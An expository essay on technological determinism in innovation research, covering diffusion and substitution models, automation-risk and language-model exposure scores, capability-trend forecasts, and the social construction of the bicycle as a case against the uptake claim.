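# Technological determinism in innovation research, and the study of social constraints on new technology

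## What is a technology-deterministic account of innovation?

Innovation research is the study of how new methods and products come into being and spread. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development determines what society does. An account of innovation is technology-deterministic when it treats people's use of a new technology as the natural result of technical progress. Many forecasts assume that people will use a technology because it has improved. Sociologists of technology reject this inference and argue that organisations, professions, rules and habits largely determine what people use, how they use it and when.

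### The basic terms

Innovation research distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion more carefully than everyday speech does. In 1886 an American, Josephine Cochrane, patented a dishwasher that cleaned plates with jets of water. Devising the machine was invention, the making of a new method. Innovation is the step from a new method to a usable product, which for Cochrane meant turning the machine into something that hotels could buy and run. Adoption is the decision by a hotel or household to use a dishwasher. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population, which a statistician might plot as the share of homes with a dishwasher each year.

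Breadth of use is the number of people or organisations that use a technology at all, and depth of use is how much of their work they do with it. For example, one family may run its dishwasher every night while its neighbours run theirs only at Christmas. A survey of who owns a dishwasher would count the two families alike. Uptake is the wider term, covering both adoption and use, including how much people use the technology and for what.

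Low uptake can have quite different causes. Capability is what a technology can do under test conditions, which for a dishwasher might mean a laboratory trial on plates with a standard coating of dirt. If the dishwasher passes the trial but people stop using it because it fails on burnt pans and in hard water, the cause is a technical shortfall. If it works well but a lease forbids tenants to alter the plumbing, the cause is a social constraint, meaning anything other than the technology's own performance and price that limits uptake. Complementary investment is the training, reorganisation and equipment that a technology needs before it yields a return, such as the new pipes and rebuilt cupboard that a willing owner has to pay for.

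An invention can exist for centuries before anyone puts it to practical use. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, gave the example of the small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity. It was an expensive toy, and nobody used steam to power industry until well over a thousand years later.

### Three claims under one word

"Determinism" can refer to three easily confused claims. The autonomy claim is that technology develops by its own logic, so once engineers have pumps, electric motors and detergents, better dishwashers will follow regardless of what anyone wants. The uptake claim is that technical progress leads people to adopt a technology, so households will buy dishwashers once the machines clean well and cheaply. The effects claim is that a technology reshapes society once people use it, so dishwashers change the amount of housework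 in a home, and perhaps also who does it.

A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others. A historian of the family might be convinced both that the dishwasher changed housework and that leases and kitchen sizes determined which families had one. An engineer might accept the autonomy claim for computer chips, whose steady improvement many people treat almost as a law of nature, and have no opinion about which offices will buy computers.

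The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, divide determinism into a theory of society (the effects claim) and a theory of technology (the autonomy claim). They find the effects claim partly true, and test it on the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup gave rise to feudalism. In White's account, stirrups held a rider firmly enough to fight at full charge, this kind of fighting needed costly horses, armour and training, and a society could support it only by giving land to a class of mounted warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but did not in England before the Norman Conquest. The effect also required other conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. They reject the autonomy claim more firmly, partly for the political reason that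 people who believe technology simply arrives will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

Some researchers have been so wary of determinism that they avoided asking about the effects of technology. *When Should Workers Embrace or Resist New Technology?* (2016) gives this as one reason few had asked directly how workers should respond to new machinery, and argues that researchers can identify a technology's effects without being determinists.

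The uptake claim sits between the other two. Forecasters need it to get from a laboratory result to a number of users, and it often goes unstated. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to conduct AI research, describes the result, in which affected communities appear only as "the assumed eventual adopters" of a technology and have no part in developing it. Sally Wyatt (2023), in *Technological Determinism*, finds something similar in the development of devices for people with epilepsy. Patients appear mainly as sources of data on attitudes, as beneficiaries or even as "obstacles to be overcome", and Wyatt thinks this affects whether anyone manages to fit the devices into patients' lives. Sociologists have criticised all three claims, but their quarrel with technology forecasters is mainly about uptake, because a forecast of how many people will use something needs some account of why they take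 it up but doesn't need the autonomy or effects claims.

### From Marx to Heilbroner

The idea of technological determinism is older than the phrase. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to this remark, although most later commentators deny that Marx was a strict determinist. The phrase apparently came from Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), an American economist and sociologist who argued that daily work with machinery changes how people think. Marx's remark and Veblen's argument are both versions of the effects claim.

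In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that inventions become inevitable once their components exist, a version of the claim that technology develops autonomously. They asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their main evidence was the large number of inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that supposedly identical inventions often differ in important ways.

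In 1922 Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of laws, customs and institutions to it. In one of his examples, American factories injured workers for decades before the states passed laws to compensate them. The concept gives society a limited role, since institutions adjust late but eventually catch up. Someone who thinks this way will interpret a slow diffusion curve as a delay in reaching a known outcome, whereas a sociologist of technology will ask whether the outcome itself has changed.

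In 1967 Heilbroner asked what evidence could support Marx's sentence. He split this into two questions, whether technology follows a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order. He answered yes to the first, with reservations. Inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what already exists, and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He thought technology follows a sequence because people cannot apply knowledge that nobody yet has and can build only what the industries of their day can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder, and a practical steam engine depended on metalworkers who could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Heilbroner said this evidence made a fixed sequence plausible enough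 to investigate but did not prove it.

Heilbroner also gave a qualified yes to the second question. The hand-mill went with craftsmen who worked at home or in small workshops, at hours that varied with the season. The steam-mill needed less-skilled workers, gathered in one place under managers and working to the machine's timetable. But the Soviet Union had much the same industrial technology as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have done better to write that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He also repeated the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's warning about engineers who said that the typewriter had brought women into offices, when Japan also had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled on what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism", in which technology is one powerful influence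 among others. Hard determinism treats it as the sole cause. Some recent critics prefer to attack a still blunter idea, that no human choice could alter the outcome. *Resisting technological inevitability*, an article about the delivery drones of the Google company Wing, calls this belief "inevitability".

The view of how technologies spread in Heilbroner's essay, the most famous determinist essay in the field, is surprisingly close to that of its critics. Heilbroner wrote that labour-saving machinery will not spread easily where labour is cheap, nor mass production where there is no mass market. His best example is interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble products from standard components. The French introduced the system first and the English developed it independently, but it did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in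 the United States, where the government supported it, wages were high and no guild traditions hindered it.

He made one large exception for market economies since about 1700, where he thought commercial considerations had largely governed the spread of new techniques, so that diffusion looked like an automatic process that nobody directed. In present-day terms, he attached a scope condition to the uptake claim, meaning a circumstance under which a general claim holds. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since defended determinism along comparable lines.

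### The linear model of innovation

A more practical version of determinism, the linear model of innovation, emerged in science policy. In this model, scientists do research, engineers develop the results into products, and the products then diffuse. People often associate it with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who argued in a 1945 report to the president that public spending on basic science would bring new products, industries and jobs. The model has probably lasted partly because it is easy to explain and helps justify research budgets.

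MacKenzie and Wajcman dispute its first step, the idea that technology is applied science. The watermill, the plough, the spinning jenny and even the steam engine owed little to earlier science. Where science and technology have grown close, since the later nineteenth century, each has influenced the other. Modern science, for example, depends on computers. Engineers also choose which science to use according to the problem in front of them. And much improvement comes after a product is on sale, through what the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called "learning by using". Dishwasher makers, for instance, can redesign their racks after watching how people load them. In such cases diffusion leads to further development, the reverse of the assumed order.

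The last step matters most for the dispute over forecasts. The linear model is often harmless as a rough order of events, since a product has to exist before anyone can buy it. It becomes deterministic when someone assumes that each stage produces the next, so that good research leads to products and good products lead to users. Hero's steam engine never got past the first stage, and interchangeable parts were put into practice in France but then failed to spread.

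### Four kinds of determinism

Few scholars now defend technological determinism in its strong form. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society affect one another, has "conclusively rejected" the doctrine. It still survives, and Dotson (2015) suggests that ordinary experience seems to confirm it. Wyatt similarly points out that people buy and use devices with very little idea of where they came from.

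*Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (Wyatt, 2008) distinguishes four kinds of determinism: justificatory, descriptive, methodological and normative. They differ more in who uses the idea, and for what purpose, than in what they assert about technology.

Justificatory determinism is technological determinism used to defend a decision. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, studied company leaders who presented mergers as an inevitable result of technology. Presenting a merger this way leaves little room for debate. Fast Company Middle East's *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist* reports a current example, in which AI advocates tell firms and workers that they will fall behind without AI.

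Descriptive determinism is the position of scholars who reject technological determinism as an explanation but recognise it in other people's thinking. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds it in a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, on the grounds that he presents AI as an outside force acting on Americans. The label only partly fits, because Sanders more or less takes the spread of AI for granted (the uptake claim) but treats its consequences as a matter for politics, proposing a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

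Normative determinism is closer to a complaint that technology has slipped out of control because people have let efficiency replace political judgement. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner are the usual examples of writers who make this complaint. Winner described a widespread conviction that "people must scramble to catch up" with developments beyond anyone's deliberation. Heilbroner similarly ended his essay by predicting that determinism would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology.

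Methodological determinism means starting an analysis with the technology and working outwards. Archaeologists have a good reason to do this, because tools survive where documents do not, and the names Stone Age and Bronze Age reflect this approach. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures*, drawing on Wyatt and the historian Lewis Mumford, argues that the habit has continued even though the reason no longer applies, and that labels like "Computer Age" are now treated as explanations.

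A researcher can follow this method while rejecting the doctrine. Suppose a sociologist studies dishwashers by visiting homes that have one and recording what changed after it arrived. The sociologist may believe that households shape their machines as much as machines shape households. But the study leaves out families who refused a dishwasher or whose landlord refused one, so the machine will tend to look like the cause of whatever followed. Joyce, Umney and colleagues (2023), in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*, observe that determinism keeps re-emerging in research on work, much of it by researchers who say they reject it. A forecaster who projects adoption from performance and price alone also starts from the technology, whatever he or she believes about society.

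## Do adoption forecasts assume that technical progress drives uptake?

Some adoption forecasts do, but the best-known ones contain no measure of technical progress. Forecasters may fit a curve to a product's early spread, estimate which parts of people's work a machine could do, or extend a trend in test results. The accusation of determinism applies to some of these methods much more than to others.

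### The charge

In *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) find a "crude technological determinism" in public promises about AI. In their account, the people who make these promises point to better neural networks, more data and cheaper computing power, and assume that uptake will follow. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski object that innovation research has found no clear link between how a technology develops and how people use it, because economic, social and political factors intervene. They add that digital technology needs complementary investment in the organisations around it.

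They criticise public debate, policy papers and expert surveys rather than forecasting models. On uptake, they rely on Everett Rogers, the American sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard text on how adoption spreads. They also forecast that AI will spread gradually and become a routine part of everyday systems. They object that AI promises are impossible to test, but their own forecast gives no date or quantity, so it is not much easier to test.

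In *Automation and the future of work*, Howcroft and Taylor criticize predictions about jobs as deterministic. They think determinism frames much of the debate over automation, and they reject what they see as unhelpful speculation, asking instead what is shaping automation and its predicted effects. They use the social shaping of technology approach, which MacKenzie and Wajcman helped to found. Joyce and colleagues also name automation and robots as the subjects on which determinism has returned most noticeably.

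A forecasting method is deterministic in the strict sense if it is based on the assumption that technical progress alone brings uptake. Testing for this means checking what inputs the method uses and whether it forecasts use or only capability.

### Diffusion curves

The most famous adoption curve comes from marketing. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, assumed in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. He tested the idea on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. The model is a single equation:

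f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which they are buying at time t. The left-hand side is therefore the rate at which people who have not yet bought are buying at time t. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of this rate that does not depend on other buyers, and may reflect advertising, for example. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. The market ceiling is a separate parameter, equal to the total number of people who will ever buy.

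Suppose a new dishwasher has p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, measured per year. At launch, the remaining buyers buy at a rate of 3% a year. Once half of them have bought, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22% a year. Solving the equation gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

which puts adoption at about 33% after five years and 81% after ten. If q is only half as large, the figures are about 21% and 52%.

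These values are plausible. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, lists averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. My example uses a high p, so dishwasher adoption starts quickly. With the notes' averages for developed countries (p = 0.001, q = 0.51), only about 2% of eventual buyers would have bought after five years and 24% after ten.

The Bass equation does not measure how well the dishwasher cleans or whether it is improving. Its main driver is imitation, a social process, so it is not strictly determinist. It is still open to the weaker criticism that it includes how strongly people copy each other but not why. The imitation coefficient, q, might be low because owners rarely see each other's kitchens, or because early buyers complain to their neighbours about floods. The equation also includes a ceiling on adoption without explaining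 it. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on the method, defines the ceiling as the number of customers in a target group, "all of whom will eventually adopt". The forecaster has to decide who belongs in that group before using the equation.

This omission can lead to large errors. The table compares the original dishwasher with two that spread more slowly. In one, people imitate each other half as much. In the other, imitation is unchanged, but leases in 40% of homes forbid changes to the plumbing. The percentages are shares of all homes, and p is 0.03 throughout.

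| Years after launch | q = 0.38, no restriction | q = 0.19, no restriction | q = 0.38, leases exclude 40% of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 21% | 20% |
| 10 | 81% | 52% | 49% |
| 20 | over 99% | 92% | 60% |

The two slower curves stay within four percentage points of each other for the first ten years, so a forecaster with ordinary survey data would have trouble telling them apart. By year 20 they are 32 points apart. To judge early which curve adoption will follow, the forecaster has to find out why some homes do not have a dishwasher.

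Forecasters have methods for working with little data, but these don't explain why people adopt a technology either. Hoffreumon and Labhard, two economists, estimate a new technology's adoption curve partly from the record of earlier technologies, and a country's curve partly from how readily its people adopt technology in general. They used OECD data on digital technologies in households and firms. Northern European countries adopted sooner and faster than South American ones, but differences between technologies were usually much larger than differences between countries. This method would treat the effect of a rule or habit that most countries share as a feature of the technology, so the result doesn't show that rules and habits matter little.

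Hoffreumon and Labhard forecast that nearly all households will use teleconferencing within ten years, but they warn that an unusual jump in 2020, the last year of their data, may have influenced the result. The pandemic pushed people onto video calls that year, although the software had not suddenly become much better. They leave the reasons behind their coefficients to later work, though economists and sociologists argued over the same question long ago in the case of hybrid corn.

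Modellers can put resistance into the formula if they want to. Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias (2012), in *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted*, simulated consumers who each adopt a product if the payoff P is positive:

P = A − u + Jn

A is the pull of the product, which combines its usefulness, advertising and price and is the same for everyone. Each consumer's resistance, u, is a random number between 0 and 1. The share of people who have already adopted is n, and J is the weight that a consumer gives to those adopters. If A is 0.01, only the 1% of people with the least resistance adopt at first. People with slightly more resistance then follow their example, and so on. If J is 1, everyone eventually adopts, and a stronger pull only makes this happen sooner. If J is below 1, adoption stops at A/(1 − J). With A at 0.01 and J at 0.9, that is 10% of the population.

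Gonçalves and colleagues then turned 2% of the consumers into "contrarians", who become less willing to adopt as more people do. In a simulated population of ten million, with A still at 0.01, this cut final adoption by about half. The effect was weaker in their smallest populations, of a thousand. Gonçalves and colleagues compared the simulation only loosely with real sales, but it shows that a small group of objectors could in principle reduce final adoption of a product that has not changed. The model cannot separate a social constraint from a high price, because price affects both the product's appeal and people's resistance to it. A forecaster would also need to know in advance how many contrarians there are.

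The Fisher-Pry substitution model is closer to determinism. In 1971 two General Electric researchers, Fisher and Pry, published a curve for cases in which a new method replaces an old one, such as synthetic fibres for natural ones. If f is the new method's share of the market, t₀ the time at which it reaches half, and b the speed of the change, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀))

In Fisher and Pry's model, the ratio of the new method's market share to the old one's grows by the same percentage every year. If a new process has 5% of the market in one year and 10% two years later, the curve puts it at 50% about eight years after the first observation and at 90% after about fourteen. Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution that had reached a few per cent would run to completion, reasoning that the new method had by then proved competitive. With p set to zero, Bass's curve has the same shape,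 but a forecaster can lower its ceiling to allow for people who will never buy.

Forecasts that assume a new technology will fully replace the old one can be badly wrong. A forecaster who treated the dishwasher as a replacement for washing by hand would have predicted one in every home. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that dishwashers reached only a fraction of households, whereas televisions and refrigerators reached practically all of them. The Fisher-Pry curve is based on past adoption rather than technical progress. It is therefore determinist in treating full adoption as inevitable, but it does not assume that technical progress is the cause.

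Forecasting models leave out much of what researchers know about adoption partly because different people do the two kinds of work. Bonnin Roca and Papachristos (2026), in *Editorial introduction to the special issue*, describe a growing disconnect between scholars who develop theories of adoption and those who build and apply forecasting models. They want forecasters to include more about behaviour and psychology, but they recognise a trade-off between a model's complexity and its explanatory power. A forecaster who adds landlords' attitudes to a dishwasher model, for example, must also forecast how those attitudes will change. *Reimagining diffusion*, an editorial on research since Rogers, describes a similar split among academic communities that rarely cite each other. Another editorial, *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies* (2026), raises the separate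 problem that extrapolating from past data often works poorly for radically new technologies.

### Forecasts from tasks

Forecasts about automation usually start from what workers do rather than from sales. The best known, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimates that 47% of US employment is at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, using descriptions of their tasks and skills from a US government database. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. They then chose nine ratings from the database for abilities that were hard to computerise, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They trained a statistical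 model to predict the 70 labels from these ratings and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up 47% of employment. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This shows that their judgements were consistent with the ratings, but not that the judgements were right, let alone that any employer would act on them.

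Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They said they did not account for wages or the price of machinery, although they noted that cotton production at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were high relative to the cost of capital. They did not try to predict laws or public acceptance, and gave the example of a £12.7 billion electronic patient records project that the British government scrapped in 2011 after doctors resisted it. They also left out machines that take over some of a worker's tasks and leave more time for the other tasks.

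But they did not keep to this limit. Elsewhere they suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, on which high-risk occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also write that the pace of solving engineering problems will determine how far computerisation goes this century. Even in the list of limitations, they expect wages to rise relative to the cost of capital in the long run, making computerisation more and more profitable. Economic conditions therefore affect when jobs are computerised but hardly whether they are, much as in Ogburn's idea of cultural lag. Many readers dropped the caveats and repeated the 47% as the share of jobs that machines would take. The charge of determinism is therefore unfair to the calculation, but it fits much of the commentary and part of the paper.

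Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% for the United States was also fragile as an estimate of technical capability. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* criticised them for assuming that machines take over whole occupations rather than single tasks, which might exaggerate how many jobs machines could do. A later estimate by the OECD used survey data on workers and put 14% of jobs across its mostly rich member countries at high risk, and 10% in the United States. Neither US figure takes law, management or public opinion into account, so these cannot explain the drop from 47% to 10%.

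The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) then checked the lower estimate against actual employment. It summarises work by Georgieff and Milanez, who followed employment in 38 occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all 21 countries, and countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others. But it grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half, and the OECD concluded that its risk estimates had predicted growth well.

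The risk scores ranked occupations fairly well but were a poor warning of mass job losses, which the OECD had not predicted. One striking exception to the ranking was food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of any group, at about 50%, but the second-fastest employment growth. The test did not measure uptake directly. Slow growth in a risky occupation might mean that employers automated it, that customers bought less, or that production moved abroad. Because the test used the OECD's scores, it can neither confirm nor refute the 47% figure.

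### Exposure scores for language models

An exposure score estimates the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. A 2018 score used crowd-sourced ratings of how well machine learning suited each task, and a 2020 score used patents. The most influential score for language models came from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Their middle estimate gives full weight to tasks that met this test with the model alone and half weight to tasks that needed additional software built on it.

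Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could speed up two of them, and it could speed up another four with extra software. The narrowest score is 2/10, or 0.2. The middle score is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4, and the widest is 0.6. The scores differ in how they count the tasks that need software someone still has to build and install, so even a pure capability score depends partly on complementary investment. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and stated that they were not predicting when people would adopt the technology.

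The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, revised its own index in 2025. It added workers' ratings of tasks and expert review to scores from AI models, and estimated that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure. It too presented this as potential exposure, not a forecast of lost jobs. Such revisions improve estimates of what AI can do, but they do not show how much it is used.

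Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame examines the gap between the two in *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on work (not the paper of the same title in the previous section). Lee describes the language-model scores as measures of potential rather than realised exposure. Whether a firm actually uses AI for a task depends on factors such as cost, available data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. AI may also have its largest effects when a firm reorganises a whole sequence of tasks, which a score that rates tasks one by one will miss.

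The technology also changes faster than the scores. A score built around text models will understate what later models can do with images, audio and code, but it may also overstate how much of this capability employers use in the meantime.

Lee gives several reasons why it is hard to forecast adoption by measuring use directly and projecting it forward. Much of the data belongs to private companies, and government surveys have little detail on tasks and come out late. A more basic problem is that firms introduce AI first where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest constraints, so results from early adopters will be a poor guide to firms with more cautious lawyers or messier records. Adoption can also be a result of economic conditions rather than a cause of them, as when a shortage of workers leads a firm to invest in AI. Lee still thinks prediction is possible, but wants researchers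 to forecast capability, adoption, changes in workflow and effects on the whole economy as separate but related targets.

The charge of determinism is therefore mostly wrong about exposure scores, because the researchers who built them say what the scores leave out. It is right when someone multiplies a score by the number of workers and presents the result as the number of jobs AI will affect by a certain date.

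### Capability trends

Capability-trend scenarios extend patterns in test results into the future. Researchers have found that a model's error changes predictably with its size, training data and computing power, which, as Lee notes, makes progress partly forecastable. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured software tasks by how long they take skilled people. They found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, models would progress from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week in a little over five doublings, or about three years.

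A forecast of capability becomes a forecast of use only if someone adds a claim about employers. People often leave that claim out, as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton did in 2016 when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

Some mathematical models leave it out by construction. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe the growth of a technology with the equation

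dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u)

where r is the growth rate and u is the ceiling. The ceiling rises when related technologies are further advanced, as when better chips make room for better software, and it never falls. Roman and Bertolotti say that y can stand for a technology's performance, for the volume of production or for demand. If these are interchangeable, the model has no place for a technology that performs well and that few people want. Here the strict charge does hold. It holds less well for the larger model they go on to build, which separates supply, demand and investment and can produce chaotic cycles of boom and bust. They warn that disillusionment, regulation or stagnation could help to bring on a new "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse. But regulation does not appear in either their growth equation or their equations for supply and demand.

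Other writers include the step from capability to use and argue that it will be short. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted that businesses have to do a lot of tedious work to fit weaker models into their operations, but argued that a "drop-in remote worker" would be much easier to integrate. On this view, firms need less complementary investment as models become more capable, so technical progress removes some of the obstacles to its own uptake. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, instead describes a fictional AI company that uses its own agents to speed up its research. The developer is therefore also the first user and does not have to persuade anyone outside the company to adopt the agents.

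Aschenbrenner's argument is serious, because much of what slows the uptake of software is the work of adapting people and procedures to it. It is weaker for constraints that do not depend on performance. A lease that forbids new plumbing rules out even a perfect dishwasher, and a hospital with a very capable AI agent still needs someone to grant it access to patient records and take responsibility for its mistakes. Researchers could test the argument by comparing firms that adopted different generations of AI. If Aschenbrenner is right, firms that adopted later generations should have needed less retraining and reorganisation to get the same amount of use.

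## Why do sociologists of technology reject determinism, and what can be said for it?

Sociologists of technology reject determinism mainly because, in the histories of particular machines, they have found several workable designs, groups of people who wanted different things from them, and a winning design that did not succeed on technical merit alone. The best defence of determinism accepts much of this. Allan Dafoe argues that people can choose the details of a machine and, for a while, whether to use it at all. But he thinks a society that keeps refusing a technology that brings wealth or military power will eventually lose out to societies that use it.

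### The case of the bicycle

The fastest bicycle of the 1870s was the penny-farthing, whose pedals turned the hub of a huge front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward one wheel circumference, about 4.3 metres for a 54-inch wheel, so bigger wheels were faster. The rider sat almost directly above the wheel, so a stone in the road could send him over the handlebars.

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, made the bicycle a main example of a new sociology of technology. Well-off young men liked the penny-farthing for its speed and spectacle. Women in long skirts and older men could hardly ride it, and some non-riders wanted bicycles banned. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility when one object means different things to different people. A relevant social group is a set of people who share an interpretation of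 the object, whether or not they use it.

Inventors offered many solutions to the problems these groups saw, including tricycles, high-wheelers with the small wheel in front and lever-driven machines. In 1879 the Englishman Harry Lawson patented a low bicycle with a chain to the back wheel. It looked much like a modern bicycle, but few people bought it. The low "safety" bicycles of the mid-1880s sold better, and by about 1898 most people took for granted that a bicycle had a chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

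Closure is the point at which the groups stop arguing and one design becomes the normal one. Sometimes a maker persuades people that the problem has gone away, for example by advertising a machine as safe. Other designs win by solving a different problem from the one their inventor had in mind. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, summarises how this happened with the air tyre. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and troublesome. Dunlop, its inventor, thought it was the best cure for vibration, but vibration did not bother racing cyclists. They accepted it once they found that it made them faster.

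The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Different groups see different problems in the same machine, so they disagree about what would count as an improvement.
- Engineers can usually build several workable designs.
- The groups settle which design wins, by persuading each other, by finding new uses for it or by having more power than their opponents.
- Technical progress therefore cannot explain by itself which technology people end up with, because people first have to settle what counts as progress.

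This matters for the uptake claim, that people adopt a technology because it has improved. A laboratory trial of dishwashers might measure how clean the plates are, but a family in a small flat may care more about noise, and a landlord about leaks. If these criteria favour different machines, a forecaster cannot predict sales from the trial results.

### The rule of symmetry

Pinch and Bijker took their method from sociologists of science. The British sociologist David Bloor had argued that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. In 1903, for example, a French physicist announced the discovery of N-rays, and a number of his colleagues thought they had seen them, but N-rays do not exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist may not say that scientists believed in X-rays because X-rays are real but in N-rays because of ambition or national pride. The sociologist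 has to look at training, instruments, reputation and persuasion in both cases.

Applied to technology, the rule forbids a historian to explain the modern bicycle by its good engineering while explaining the penny-farthing by the vanity of young men. This guards against a common mistake, in which a historian starts from today's bicycle, works backwards, and arranges the machines that resemble it as steps towards it. The historian leaves out the tricycles and lever-driven machines, or treats them as errors. The history then looks like steady progress towards the only possible result, although Lawson's chain-driven machine was on sale, and selling badly, before the penny-farthing reached the height of its popularity.

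In the weaker form of the rule, a historian considers every kind of cause, including technical performance, for both successes and failures. Pinch and Bijker describe a stronger form for science, in which researchers look for explanations in the social world rather than the natural world. That form is hard to defend for machines. No group, however powerful, has ever got a perpetual-motion machine to work, because physical laws prevent it. The weaker form is enough to support the case against winners' histories, and it leaves open how much of the explanation is technical.

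### Objections to the premises

Hardly anyone denies that different groups see different problems, but scholars dispute which groups a historian should count. Langdon Winner's *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) argues that constructivists, as followers of this approach are called, study the groups that took part in the argument over a design and ignore both the people it affected who had no say and the options that were never discussed. The bicycle study does better than this suggests, since it includes women who could not ride and people who hated cyclists. But both groups left traces in newspapers and advertisements, and factory workers who complained about a new machine only to each other would be much harder to find.

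A related problem is that a manufacturer with capital and a patent has more influence on a design than a customer who can only decline to buy it. *The Social Construction of Technology*, an article by Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman, therefore proposes adding ideas from organisational sociology and political economy to Pinch and Bijker's scheme. A researcher would then ask who was able to take part in the argument over a design, as well as who did.

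There is a technical objection to the premise that engineers could have built several designs. The penny-farthing needed its huge wheel only because the pedals drove it directly. With a chain and gears, a 30-inch wheel that turns 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals covers the same 4.3 metres as a 54-inch wheel. Once manufacturers could make strong, cheap chains, riders could go as fast without sitting so high, and the penny-farthing lost its main advantage. Much of its decline was therefore due to better chains, whatever the various social groups thought of it. Engineers had several workable designs to choose from in 1880, but fewer by 1890.

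A more serious objection is that a choice among designs does not show that people could have avoided the whole class of technology. All the rival machines were pedal-driven vehicles for one or two people. A forecaster who predicted in 1880 that millions of people would soon ride such vehicles would have been right, even if they had drawn the wrong machine. Constructivist case studies usually start after inventors have begun competing to build something, so they provide little evidence about whether somebody would have built it anyway.

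Constructivists can reply that the choice of design affects how many people adopt a technology. The bicycle boom came in the 1890s, after the safety bicycle and the air tyre. If the penny-farthing had become the standard design, cycling would have been a sport for athletic young men. Whether bicycles spread therefore depends partly on which design wins. It is fair to conclude that the bicycle study refutes a forecast of one particular design but only weakens a forecast about bicycles in general.

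The air tyre shows the limits of the premise that groups settle the outcome. It won because it was faster, which anyone could check with a stopwatch. But speed decided the matter only because racing cyclists and their public had influence. Had most cyclists been elderly commuters, the tyre would have had to win by reducing vibration. A complete explanation needs both the tyre's speed and the influence of the people who valued it. The medieval historians Deborah Deliyannis, Hendrik Dey and Paolo Squatriti similarly say in *Fifty Early Medieval Things* (2019) that knowing which groups wanted a windmill does not explain how anyone managed to build one. They also say that constructivists overlook the difference between a society that lacks a technique and one that has it but does not use it.

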